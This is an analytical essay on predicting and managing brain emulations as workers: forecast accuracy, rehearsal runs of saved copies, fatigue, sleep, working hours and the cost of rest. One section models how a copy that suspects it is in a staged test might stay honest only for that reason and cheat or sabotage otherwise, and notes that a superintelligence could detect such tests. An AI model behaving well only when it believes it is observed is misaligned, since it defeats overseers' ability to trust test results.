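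Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excludes companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Speed weakens this example. A committee of emulations running 1,000 times faster than a human brain could debate a question for a subjective hour and reply in 3.6 seconds. An outsider could talk to the committee almost as if it were one person, even though its members argued, misunderstood each other and took votes. A million well-organised copies from many originals could therefore reasonably count as both a speed and a collective superintelligence under the definitions in Bostrom's book.

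Knowledge of human limits would still help to predict brain emulations. Some tasks, such as learning a profession, consist of steps that one mind must take in order, so adding copies would not speed them up. The minimum clock time for such a task is its subjective time divided by the emulation's speed factor. Training that takes five subjective years would take about 44 hours at a factor of 1,000, unless someone who already had the training could be copied instead. No one can calculate such a minimum for a superintelligence of unknown design.

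The outside world would slow the copies down as well. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, points out that even very fast minds would have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people. Suppose that waiting takes up a share w of a project when people do it at normal speed, and that thinking takes up the rest. The whole project would then go faster by a factor of

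1 / (w + (1 − w)/k).

If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would finish it only about ten times sooner. Any fast mind would face the same delay unless it could manage with fewer experiments. People know roughly how many experiments human researchers need, so they could estimate the number more accurately for emulations than for a mind that might reason in some new way.

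The limits of one person's understanding would be less useful for predicting what a group of emulations could do than for predicting a single one. Hanson observes that groups already manage systems more complex than any one member could. A single copy might be unable to hold a 10,000-page proof in mind, but a thousand copies could each check ten pages and compare results. To conclude that a million emulations could never complete a task, a forecaster would have to show that the task cannot be divided or that some step is beyond any human mind.

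Such a step would require a quality superintelligence, and adding more or faster copies of human minds would not by itself produce one. Grace reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so the copies might build a better kind of mind. Knowing human limits would help a forecaster estimate how long that would take, but would help much less in predicting what the new mind would do.

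## How well people can be predicted, and what copying adds

Research on people can predict a new emulation only as well as it could have predicted the original. Social scientists have measured the accuracy of predictions about people's family life and work.

### Forecasting a family's future

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study that has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers supplied 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and children, and from tests during home visits. Researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been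 evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. The researchers built their models with access to the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes they had held back.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from guessing the average),

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than guessing the average every time. Of 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11 per cent smaller, since √(1 − 0.2) is 0.89. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' forecasts were also closer to one another than to the truth, and the hardest families to predict were those with unusual outcomes. That is a poor omen for forecasts about the exceptional people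 whom Hanson expects employers to copy.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports poor predictions for 484 outcomes from the same study, so an unlucky choice of six outcomes probably doesn't explain the earlier result. The researchers tried up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes, such as the teenager's height and the household's income, were much easier to predict. The median was 0.11 for outcomes about only a parent and 0.02 for those about only the teenager, which is mildly encouraging because Hanson expects most emulations to be mature adults. These results are provisional, since the researchers have so far used only half of their sample.

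Both projects predicted events in individual families six years ahead. An employer can more easily predict how many contracts a worker will check next week.

### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

Psychologists have spent decades comparing candidates' scores on hiring tests with their performance at work. The correlation between the two is the test's validity. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined reviews that pool many such studies. Structured interviews had the highest average validity, at 0.42, compared with 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for tests of general mental ability.

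These figures include a correction for unreliable performance ratings. In 59 studies of job-knowledge tests, the average correlation with measured performance was 0.31. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60 and divided 0.31 by the square root of 0.60, which gives 0.40. They dropped many of the corrections that earlier reviewers had also made for the narrow range of scores among people who already have jobs. A well-known 1998 summary had put the correlations for both interviews and mental ability at 0.51.

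Suppose a lawyer scores one standard deviation above the average applicant, higher than about 84 per cent of them, on a test with a validity of 0.4. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, her expected performance is 0.4 standard deviations above average. The spread around that expectation is √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92 standard deviations, almost as wide as the spread among all applicants. She has about a 67 per cent chance of performing better than average. An employer who chooses the higher scorer of two random applicants will get the better worker about 63 per cent of the time.

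If the employer hires 1,000 different lawyers with that same score, their individual deviations from the prediction mostly cancel, and the uncertainty about their average shrinks to 0.92/√1,000, or 0.03. The average will very probably fall between 0.34 and 0.46. A weak test can therefore predict a large group's average well, as long as the validity figure is right for the workplace. It may not be, since Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the validity of job-knowledge tests falls below 0.23 in about one setting in ten.

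A thousand copies of one lawyer would not give the employer the same protection. If something about her makes her worse than her score suggests, every copy is worse in the same way, and the uncertainty about their average stays near 0.92. If the copies came in equal numbers from 300 lawyers, it would fall to about 0.05. A test score is therefore a riskier guide to the output of many copies of one person than to that of an ordinary workforce of the same size. But an employer of emulations can watch one copy work before making the rest.

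### Running the copy to find out

Sara McLanahan, one of the challenge's organisers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2020) that the results might have been poor either because luck plays a major role in people's lives or because social scientists' theories leave out important variables. A copy of someone's brain could supply missing variables but would not remove luck.

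Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to look for reasons why life outcomes are hard to predict. An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), divides the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome among people with the same values on the recorded variables. Learning error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true average for those people. Better statistical methods can reduce only the learning error.

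"Irreducible" here means irreducible with those variables. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that an outcome can be hard to predict from one set of facts without being random. Richer information sometimes helps. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, though its result may not carry over to other generations or countries.

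An emulation's saved state would contain far more about a person than any survey or essay. The file's owner could get a forecast by running it, though nobody could read one directly from the file. Suppose the firm that employs the emulated lawyer wants to know whether she will accept the other side's offer on Tuesday. On Monday evening it saves her state, runs a copy on a spare machine and presents the offer to the copy in a virtual office. At 1,000 times human speed, an eight-hour rehearsal takes about 29 seconds. Some outcomes still could not be predicted this way. For example, whether a worker loses her job depends partly on her employer's finances, which no scan of her brain would contain.

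The same method gives a better forecast of output than a hiring test. Suppose the lawyer's output varies from day to day about as much as average output varies between lawyers. After 25 trial days, the firm's estimate of her average would have a typical error of 1/√25, or 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 after the test. At 1,000 times human speed, those days would take 12 minutes. An employer could learn as much about an ordinary recruit from a probation period, but only about that one worker, whereas the results of the emulation's trial would apply to every copy loaded from the same file.

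### Older copies and staged situations

Hanson expects emulations to learn about their own futures by watching older copies in the same job. In an economy that doubles every month, older copies would be useful guides only if they ran fast. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy with 30 more subjective years of experience would have started only 11 days earlier in calendar time. At 100 times human speed, it would have started 3.6 months earlier, and its job may no longer exist.

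The forecast could also change the behavior it predicts. A young copy who sees that an older copy grew bored with tax law might choose another field. The older copy never had that warning, so her career would no longer show how the younger copy's will go.

Hanson also imagines clans coaching their members through a voice in the head, using statistics from similar copies. He accepts that this advice may be less useful once teams have formed their own cultures.

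Other arrangements use copies to answer a specific question. Suppose one emulation holds secret evidence and wants to convince another. Each sends a short-lived copy into what Hanson calls a "safe", a closed setting that lets out only a single yes or no. The first copy shows the evidence to the second, which reports whether it is convinced. The second emulation then knows whether the evidence would convince her, but she doesn't learn the secret. Hanson also thinks emulations could afford to save archive copies every five subjective minutes, which could help a court establish what someone knew or intended.

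Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. An employer could use one to see whether a copy would take a bribe. Such a test could be expensive if it needs intelligent background characters, which Hanson thinks would usually cost too much. Testing a lawyer in a simulated negotiation with a client and two opposing lawyers, for example, might take three more emulations and cost about four times as much as running the lawyer alone.

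### Why the next run may differ

Signalling in real brains is partly random, and a faithful model might have to include that randomness. Each unit's next state would then depend on a random number as well as on its current state and inputs. A computer can generate such numbers from a starting value, so an engineer who saves that value and every input can replay a run exactly. But a replay only repeats a day that has already happened, while the firm wants to know about a new day with new random numbers.

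Suppose the firm runs the lawyer's Tuesday 100 times with fresh random numbers, and she accepts the offer in 70 of the runs. The firm can then estimate her chance of accepting at about 70 per cent, give or take five percentage points. More runs would narrow that margin but wouldn't show which choice she will make on the day. If 1,000 copies each receive the same offer, about 700 should accept, and a total below 600 or above 800 would be surprising. So randomness in the model mainly makes individual acts harder to forecast, while the firm can still forecast the odds of each choice and the totals across many copies fairly well. Reruns would also help with McLanahan's question by showing how often the same person in the same situation makes a different choice.

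The inputs would also differ between the rehearsal and the real run. A client might cough, or an email might arrive a minute late. In some systems, including the weather, small differences grow rapidly. If the difference between two runs doubled every ten subjective minutes, a difference of one part in a million would grow to full size after about 20 doublings, or 200 minutes. Making the rehearsal a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about 100 minutes.

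Nobody knows how fast such differences would grow in an emulated brain. Many might fade, because habits return people to familiar behavior. Two copies who hear different jokes at breakfast will probably both still start reading the lease at page one. Growing differences would most reduce the accuracy of forecasts of individual acts, such as the wording of a reply. Forecasts of totals would stay more accurate if the copies worked separately, because their departures from the rehearsal would tend to cancel out. They would cancel less among copies who worked in teams and picked up shared habits. If 1,000 copies worked in ten such teams, a forecaster might have closer to ten independent cases than a thousand.

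A copy might also suspect a test. Hanson thinks emulations in unusual situations would wonder whether they were in a simulation, and would be especially loyal and reliable as a result. Suppose a copy would gain G by cheating in a real situation, would lose L by cheating in a test, and thinks the chance of a test is q. Cheating then pays on average only if

(1 − q)G > qL.

If a copy would gain as much from dishonesty as she would lose by being caught in a test, she stays honest once she thinks a test is more likely than not. If the gain is ten times the loss, she has to be more than 91 per cent sure of a test before honesty is the better choice. This calculation leaves out conscience and concern for her clan's reputation. But a copy who will end that evening has little of her own to lose, so suspecting a test might not be enough to keep her honest when the prize is large.

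The same suspicion makes the trial weaker evidence. If a copy refuses a bribe because she suspects a test, her refusal shows little about what she would do if she were sure the offer was real. Reloading the saved file removes any memory of previous trials, but she would still know that employers run them. This mainly weakens claims that she would never do something, such as steal. It also makes individual acts harder to predict when the stakes are high. Forecasts of routine output would be less affected, unless she works harder when she thinks someone is watching.

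Trials cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage, and even in those situations they are a poor way to prove that something never happens. If n varied, independent trial days pass without sabotage, the daily chance of sabotage could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a daily chance of one in a million, the firm would need about three million days without sabotage.

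All four kinds of forecast could fail in a situation that no earlier copy has faced. An employer could not use the lawyer's record of checking leases to predict how she would act if she had to dismiss a colleague, how much her copies would differ in doing it, or how much work they would finish afterwards. The employer also could not infer from that record that she would never take revenge. Research on people is useful again here, because many people have dismissed colleagues even if no copy of this lawyer has. Some limits of human ability, such as reading speed, would also still apply.

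### Being human and being repeatable

None of these trials requires the program to be human. A chess program that starts from the same position, with the same settings and random numbers, will choose the same move. Its owner can test a copy on a million positions before a tournament. Engineers could test a mind with a completely nonhuman design in the same way if they had its complete file and enough hardware to run it.

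Repeatability is a better basis than research on ordinary people for predicting what a particular emulation will do in a familiar job. Hiring tests leave most of the difference between workers unexplained, while a trial can measure the worker the employer plans to copy. Caplan says in his comments at Econlib that employers will choose "robot-like humans" to emulate. If he is right, research on ordinary people would be even less useful, and trials would matter more.

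A copy's human origin matters more for prediction before the first trial, when an employer has to decide whom to copy and what to test for, and when the copy meets a situation no trial has covered. An unmodified emulation would also have only human skill at recognizing a staged test, whereas a superintelligence might notice clues that its testers had missed.

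## Breaks, sleep, weekends and vacations: which needs a copy would inherit

The owner of the first emulation would have to plan its working week before any trial had shown how long it could work. Research on how people rest is the obvious starting point. But even if Hanson is right that nobody could edit the need for rest out of a human mind, copying might not reproduce that need, depending on what makes people tire.

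People may need rest partly because of how their neurons excite or quiet one another. An emulation made from a scan that captured this wiring would inherit that need. Brain chemistry may also contribute. If people tire because some substance builds up around their neurons, an emulation will tire in the same way only if its makers included that substance in their equations. Some tiredness comes from the rest of the body, for example from a stiff back, and an emulation would have a stiff back only if its makers simulated one.

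In a simple model of the chemical kind, something builds up with effort and drains away in proportion to how much of it there is:

F(t + 1) = F(t) + aE(t) − cF(t).

Here F is the amount of the substance, E is the effort a person makes in each period, and a and c set how fast the substance builds up and drains. Under steady effort, F stops rising when it reaches aE/c. In an emulation, F would be part of the internal state that each unit carries from moment to moment. If the modellers left it out, the emulation would never tire in this way. They might not notice the omission, because F changes over hours and a model tuned to a few minutes of recorded brain activity could match the recording well without it.

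### Breaks

Short breaks improve how people feel more reliably than how well they work. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less, with 2,335 participants in 22 samples. People who took the breaks reported 0.36 standard deviations more vigour and 0.35 less fatigue than the comparison groups. If the scores follow bell curves, a random person from the rested group would feel more vigorous than a random person from the comparison group about 60 per cent of the time. The rested groups also performed better, but only by 0.16 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

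The effect of breaks on performance depended on the type of work. Breaks after clerical tasks raised performance by 0.56 standard deviations, though that figure comes from only two samples, and breaks after creative tasks raised it by 0.38. For breaks after mentally demanding tasks, the estimate was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Longer breaks helped more, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from very draining work. They rated only four of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias. Checking contracts is probably more like the demanding tasks than the clerical ones, so an employer would have little reason to expect five-minute breaks to raise an emulated lawyer's output.

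Schubert and Wang (2025), in *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, found a larger effect with a task they chose because people tire of it quickly. They paid 832 lower-income online workers in South Africa to do an attention test in five ten-minute segments. They randomly assigned most of the workers either to work through the third segment or to spend it listening to a recorded relaxation exercise. The workers who rested earned 23 per cent more in the last two segments, which made up for the segment they had missed, but those two segments also paid at a higher rate. If every segment had paid the same, a 23 per cent gain would have earned the rested workers the equivalent of 2.46 segments' pay over the last three segments, against 3 for those who worked straight through.

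When Schubert and Wang offered workers the break, only 19 per cent chose it. Workers who had gone without one guessed that resting would lower their earnings by about 5 per cent, but it raised earnings by about 9 per cent, including a small payment for attention to the recording. A faithful emulation would probably misjudge its need for rest in the same way, so its employer should not rely on asking it. Running two copies from the same file, one with a break and one without, would be more informative than asking.

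Why thinking tires people is harder to explain. *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 40 people did memory and task-switching exercises for more than six hours in one day. Twenty-four of them did a hard version and 16 an easy one. After every short block, the participants also chose between a smaller reward that required little waiting or effort and a €50 reward that required more, such as a longer wait or half an hour of extra mental work or cycling.

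As the day went on, people in the hard group increasingly chose the options that required less patience or effort, while the easy group showed no such shift. But the hard group's accuracy on the exercises fell no faster than the easy group's, and both groups reported the same increase in fatigue. Wiehler and colleagues think that people stayed accurate because correct answers earned money, even though concentrating had become more taxing. If that is right, a tired emulation might keep checking clauses accurately but recommend whichever settlement ended the negotiation soonest, and an employer who counted only pages would miss the change.

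Brain scans pointed to a possible chemical cause. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in a part of the prefrontal cortex used for deliberate control. Glutamate is the main chemical neurons use to excite one another. Wiehler and colleagues propose that it builds up outside the cells during hard thinking, and that the brain limits the build-up by making further control take more effort. They say the evidence is only correlational. The groups also differed mainly because glutamate fell in the easy group, which they had not expected.

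Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argues that the difference in glutamate between the groups was too large for the explanation to be right. The difference was about 10 per cent, or roughly 1 millimole per litre. The space outside the cells makes up only about a fifth of the cortex, so if all the extra glutamate were there, its concentration would be about 5 millimoles per litre. Neurons die within minutes at about a hundredth of that concentration. Möller suggests that the easy group may have turned its task into a routine, but still finds it plausible that hard thinking uses up some resource.

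His objection is strong against glutamate outside the cells, but it doesn't rule out other chemical causes. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, propose that the brain rations effort to protect its glycogen, an energy store in support cells called astrocytes. In *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, levels of glutamate, lactate and aspartate in another frontal region predicted how willing people were to exert mental effort. A model that simulated neurons but not astrocytes and their fuel would miss any fatigue that depends on them.

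Fatigue also depends at least partly on signalling in particular brain circuits, which a good copy would contain. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) briefly disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex by stimulating it through the skull, then offered people a series of choices about whether to do mental work. The participants became more reluctant to make an effort in general, but according to the model that Soutschek and Tobler fitted to the choices, work they had already done tired them less.

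An emulation would probably inherit boredom and a growing reluctance to concentrate, since both affect how a person weighs effort against reward. The reluctance might grow faster or slower than it did in the original person if the model left out part of the brain's chemistry. The aching muscles and joints that first led ergonomists to recommend short breaks would disappear unless the virtual body reproduced them.

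Even if a copy inherited the human need for breaks perfectly, an employer would still have to work out when to schedule them. The University of Virginia's Darden business school describes a model by Manel Baucells and Lin Zhao for jobs that a worker cannot do at half effort. The best schedule in their model starts and ends the day with work, with breaks in between. They based the model's numbers on how elite swimmers pace a race, so the general pattern may hold for office work, but the timings probably do not.

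### Sleep

Too little sleep harms attention, and the harm accumulates. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to four or six hours in bed for 14 nights. The volunteers' attention lapsed more often as the days passed, although they soon noticed little further increase in sleepiness. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* cites the same experiment as showing no significant cumulative change in the stages of sleep. An engineer who checked only that an emulation passed through normal sleep stages could therefore miss a growing deficit in its attention.

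Milder sleep loss also harms people in everyday life. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods*, healthy adults spent ten days sleeping 30 per cent less than they needed while otherwise living normally. Every measure got worse, including their speed and accuracy on a daily test of attention.

After losing sleep, people recover some abilities sooner than others. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* reports an experiment in which volunteers spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had one recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and the more mental work they could do, but their sustained attention, sleepiness and mood did not follow the same pattern. A single fatigue variable like F could not reproduce this. A model would need several variables,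 each with its own rate of recovery, and if its makers got only some of them right, the emulation could be tired in ways that no human manager would recognise.

Sleep is linked less strongly to output than to attention. Pedro Bessone and colleagues (2021) employed low-income adults in Chennai to enter data and helped them sleep about half an hour longer each night. The extra sleep at night did not raise their output. Short afternoon naps at the workplace raised productivity but took up working time. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue*, a seven-week study of 32 volunteers, also reports a benefit from habitual naps.

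These results do not contradict Van Dongen's, because taking several hours of sleep away from healthy volunteers is a much larger change than adding half an hour to a short and broken night. The Chennai workers also slept in hot, noisy homes, so the extra half hour may have been poor sleep. An emulation's virtual bedroom could be as cool and quiet as its owner liked, which would remove one cause of poor sleep and make it harder to predict what an extra half hour would do for a copy.

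Whether an emulation would need to sleep depends on what sleep is for. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli argue that learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, and that sleep weakens them again while keeping most of the differences in strength between them. Without this weakening, synapses would use more and more energy and eventually have little room left to strengthen, so the brain would struggle to learn anything new.

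If a computer model learned by the same rules as the original brain, its synapses would gradually strengthen in the same way, although it would not run short of sugar or oxygen. Suppose, for illustration, that each waking day raised their average strength by 1 per cent and nothing brought it down again. The average would double in about 70 subjective days, which is less than two hours of clock time at a speed factor of 1,000. On this theory, a faithful copy would have to sleep unless engineers understood the process well enough to rebalance its synapses another way. The theory has critics, partly because other researchers have seen new connections form in the brains of mice that slept after learning.

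Another theory is that the brain clears its waste during sleep. In 2013 Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues reported that fluid cleared waste from the brains of mice much faster when they were asleep than when they were awake. But in 2024 a group that included Nicholas Franks of Imperial College London reported that clearance was slower in mice that were asleep or under anaesthetic. Defenders of the earlier finding have criticised the 2024 group's methods.

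An emulation's simulated neurons would produce no waste to wash out, so it would not need sleep for cleaning, whichever group is right. The dispute still affects the forecast, because a copy might manage on far less than eight hours if cleaning explains much of human sleep. If it explains little, more of the night is probably spent on work that a copy would also have to do.

An emulation might also feel sleepy when it didn't need sleep, or need sleep without feeling sleepy. Sleepiness comes partly from a daily clock in a small cluster of neurons and partly from adenosine, a substance that builds up in the waking brain and whose effects caffeine blocks. A good model of the clock's neurons would make an emulation drowsy every night even if it no longer needed sleep. If the model left out adenosine, the emulation could stay alert all night even though its synapses needed the rebalancing that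 sleep provides. That error would be more dangerous, because the emulation would make more and more mistakes without feeling that anything was wrong.

### Long weeks and days off

The best-known evidence on long working weeks comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The government suspended its limits on hours, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee sent investigators to compare hours with output, and Pencavel (2014) reanalysed their records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*. Most of the workers were women. Most were paid by the piece, so the factories had good reason to count output carefully.

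Pencavel, an economist at Stanford, defines a worker's effective labour as L = E × H, where E is effort per hour and H is hours. If effort falls steadily as the week gets longer, so that E = p − qH, then

L = pH − qH²,

which rises to a peak and then falls. The factory records show a related pattern. Output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, and more slowly after that. The threshold was 49 hours a week, according to Kohli, in *You really can work longer hours without killing your productivity*, who adds that output was highest at about 63 hours and much the same at 70 hours as at 56. The last two figures fit together, because a curve of this shape that peaks at 63 has equal heights seven hours to either side.

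A rough reconstruction shows how little the later hours were worth. Let each hour up to the 49th count as one full hour of work, and let the value of further hours fall steadily to zero at the 63rd. For weeks longer than 49 hours, output in full hours is then

L = H − (H − 49)²/28.

On this curve, the 60-hour week that Hanson expects of emulations produces the equivalent of 55.7 full hours of work, and the last hour adds only about a quarter of a full hour. His seven-day week of 84 hours produces 40.3, hardly more than a 40-hour week. The 84-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest week in Pencavel's main set of observations was 72.5 hours. But it suggests that the output of emulations working long weeks could depend heavily on whether they tire as munitions workers did.

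Working without a day of rest seems to have done harm beyond that of the long hours themselves. The committee concluded that seven days' labour produced only six days' output. According to soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, Pencavel estimated the loss at about 10 per cent, which would mean that seven equal days produced about 6.3 days' output. If this summary is accurate, including Sunday work in the equation also moves the peak of output to 68 hours. Some of the damage attributed to long hours in a simpler equation may therefore come from having no day off.

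Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, hypothesizes that a long week tires people more and leaves them less time to recover, so they start the following week already tired. In the equation for F, the size of this effect depends on how much fatigue each night removes. Suppose each working day adds one unit of fatigue and each night removes half of the total. The worker ends Monday with 1 unit and Friday with 1.94, and after a free weekend starts the next Monday with 0.24. If each night removed nine-tenths instead, the worker would end Friday with only 1.11 units, and the weekend would make almost no difference.

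An emulation's need for days off would depend heavily on how completely it recovered overnight. Biology sets the rate of recovery in a person, but someone has to measure or guess it for a computer model. If the guess were even slightly too high, the emulation could end up never needing a weekend off.

Nothing in the brain is known to keep a seven-day rhythm. *Dynamics of recovery sleep* calls five days of work followed by two of rest a "socially engrained" pattern. A new emulation would remember a lifetime of weekends and probably resent losing them, but it might do just as well with one day off in four. Hanson's forecast of weekends is more likely to be right about what emulations would be used to than about what they would need.

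Some factory problems would disappear even if the copy were perfect. The wartime committee found that women who stayed on night shifts produced much less than day workers, and blamed the difficulty of sleeping properly by day. People who alternated between weeks of days and weeks of nights produced about as much on either shift. An emulation's owner could set the virtual sun to match the emulation's working hours, so that it never had to work at night by its own clock.

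### Vacations

Studies of vacations have mostly measured how people feel afterwards, and much less often how much they produce. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* pooled 13 studies of 1,428 people, whose vacations lasted 11 days on average, and found that their well-being improved by 0.25 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, there is about a 57 per cent chance that someone just back from vacation would feel better than a random person who had not been away.

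Grant, Buchanan and Shockley (2025) re-examined how vacations affect well-being in *I Need a Vacation* because earlier pooled research had found small, short-lived benefits and many new studies had appeared since. Gaulin reports in the magazine Lab Manager that they covered 32 studies in nine countries and found larger, longer-lasting benefits. The gain lasts 43 days on average, according to UNC Charlotte's *Ryan Grant explains how vacation time impacts employee well-being* (2026). The University of Georgia's *Vacations are good for employee well-being, and the effects are long lasting* explains that longer vacations help more, but well-being may also drop more steeply once people return home.

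UNC Charlotte says that performance improves along with well-being but gives no figure for output, and the analysis by Grant and colleagues is mainly about well-being. Someone who feels refreshed may work faster or may only enjoy the work more. These averages don't show which is true, and an employer would need to know that to forecast how many contracts an emulation will check.

If an 11-day vacation helped for 43 days, a worker would need almost seven such vacations a year to benefit continuously. Few people get that much time off, so most data on human output come from people who no longer benefit from their last vacation. An employer could use those data for emulations that rarely took vacations, but they would be a poor guide to emulations that never took any, since hardly any human worker goes decades without one.

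No one has traced the benefit of vacations to a particular substance or circuit. People on vacation sleep more, see their families, go to new places and stop thinking about work, and any of these might help. A copy would keep the original's attachments and curiosity, so it would very likely still want vacations. Sunlight and long walks would help it only if the simulation reproduced their effects on the body. Of the needs Hanson mentions, a liking for vacations is among the easiest to predict in a copy, but little evidence shows how much less an emulation would produce without them.

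### From human workers to emulated ones

Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had found little academic work on people who work close to 80 hours a week, so he asked readers who had done it for a year or more to describe what they gave up. He counted commuting, school and childcare as work. One reader who replied had in effect three jobs (caring for a three-year-old daughter, doing research and writing grant proposals) and was about to make large life changes to stop working such long hours. A later survey of people with 80-hour weeks would miss this reader and include mainly those who could tolerate the hours.

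Hanson also compared weekdays with weekends in the 2010 American Time Use Survey, whose averages cover everyone aged 15 and over, including people without jobs. He noted that people slept and ate for about as long on both, but spent much less time on art, religion and social events during the week. This is right in proportional terms, since people slept only a tenth less on weekdays, 8.38 hours compared with 9.34 on weekend days. But the average person worked 3.07 hours more on a weekday and slept 0.96 hours less, which was a larger drop in hours than for either television or socialising.

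Long hours may therefore lower people's output partly by making them sleep less, and an emulation could avoid much of that. Household tasks, shopping and travelling to work took up another 2.7 hours of the average weekday. An emulation with no house to clean and no commute could work 12 hours, sleep eight, and have four to itself. If lost sleep explains much of the decline Pencavel found, an emulation's output might peak well beyond 63 hours a week. Nobody has measured how much of the decline comes from lost sleep and how much from the work itself.

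Munitions work also differed from the work an emulation would do. The workers lifted and shaped metal, stood for long periods, and handled chemicals that turned their skin yellow, so some of their fatigue was muscular and some of their illness was poisoning. Pencavel concedes that researchers used to thousands of data points might find his evidence almost anecdotal. But the workers in each group did the same job in the same workshop, which makes them a better model for a thousand copies of one person than most modern samples.

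Only some of the long-run harms of overwork depend on the body. Schubert and Wang cite an estimate that burnout costs Sweden 2.3 per cent of its labour income, and another that mortality there fell by 15 per cent when working hours fell by 13 per cent in the 1920s. An emulation has no biological heart, so most of the effect on mortality would not apply to it. Burnout is a change in how a person feels about working, so an emulation that worked for subjective decades could burn out as its original might have.

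Economists disagree about how cutting ordinary working hours affects output. According to Pencavel, Edward Denison conjectured in 1962 that people working 40 hours a week would lose only 6 per cent of their output if they cut their hours by a tenth. The munitions records, where output was proportional to hours below 49, imply that they would lose 10 per cent. Pencavel also describes factory owners who shortened the working day with apparent success, such as William Mather, who cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 in 1893. Most other private employers doubted his result, and 48 hours did not become the norm in British industry for another 25 years.

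Researchers agree mostly on the direction of the effects. People who sleep too little for days make more errors, and beyond some point another hour of work adds less than the hour before. A forecaster could reasonably expect both in an unmodified emulation that models the brain's slow chemistry as well as its wiring. The exact figures, such as eight hours of sleep or a peak at 63 hours of work, come from particular people with bodies, homes and commutes, so they may not hold for emulations. An employer could get better figures by starting two copies from the same file and giving one a 50-hour week and the other a 70-hour week. At a speed factor of 1,000, a subjective year for each copy would take less than nine hours.

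## What rest costs, and how short-lived copies avoid it

An emulation that sleeps and takes weekends off still uses computing power while it rests. If it works for a fraction U of its subjective hours, its employer has to pay for 1/U hours of running for each hour of work.

Suppose the emulated lawyer works eight hours a day, five days a week, 48 weeks a year. That is 1,920 of the year's 8,760 hours, so U is about 22 per cent, and the firm pays for 4.6 hours of running time for every hour she spends on contracts. If she is closer to the workaholic Hanson expects, working 12 hours a day, six days a week, 50 weeks a year, her total is 3,600 hours. U rises to 41 per cent, and each hour of work takes 2.4 hours of running time.

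Employers of human workers pay for rest too, because wages have to cover rent and food on days off. But in Hanson's competitive economy, a firm that stopped paying for rest could undercut its rivals by a wide margin.

### Why speed doesn't help

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed gets eight subjective hours of sleep in 28.8 seconds and takes a two-week vacation in about 20 minutes. But if a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed, as Hanson assumes, the firm pays as much for the lawyer's rest as it would at human speed.

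Pausing her would use almost no computing power, but she would resume exactly as tired as before, because nothing in the model changes while the program is stopped.

Resting at a faster speed does save clock time. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, suggests that emulations would speed up for their leisure, so that a worker could take a whole day off and return to her colleagues two minutes later. Suppose a project needs 3,600 hours of the lawyer's own work, on the 12-hour schedule. If she works and rests at 1,000 times human speed, the project takes 8.8 hours of clock time, including 5.2 hours of rest. If she rests at 10,000 times human speed instead, it takes 4.1 hours, but the firm's computing bill stays the same.

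### Copying the rested worker

A firm could avoid most of that cost with short-lived copies. It lets the lawyer sleep, briefs her on the day's work and saves her state. Then it loads a copy for each contract and ends that copy when the contract is done. The copies work for their whole lives, so each hour of work takes only one hour of running. For the same work, a lawyer who keeps office hours costs 4.6 times as much, and one on the 12-hour schedule costs 2.4 times as much.

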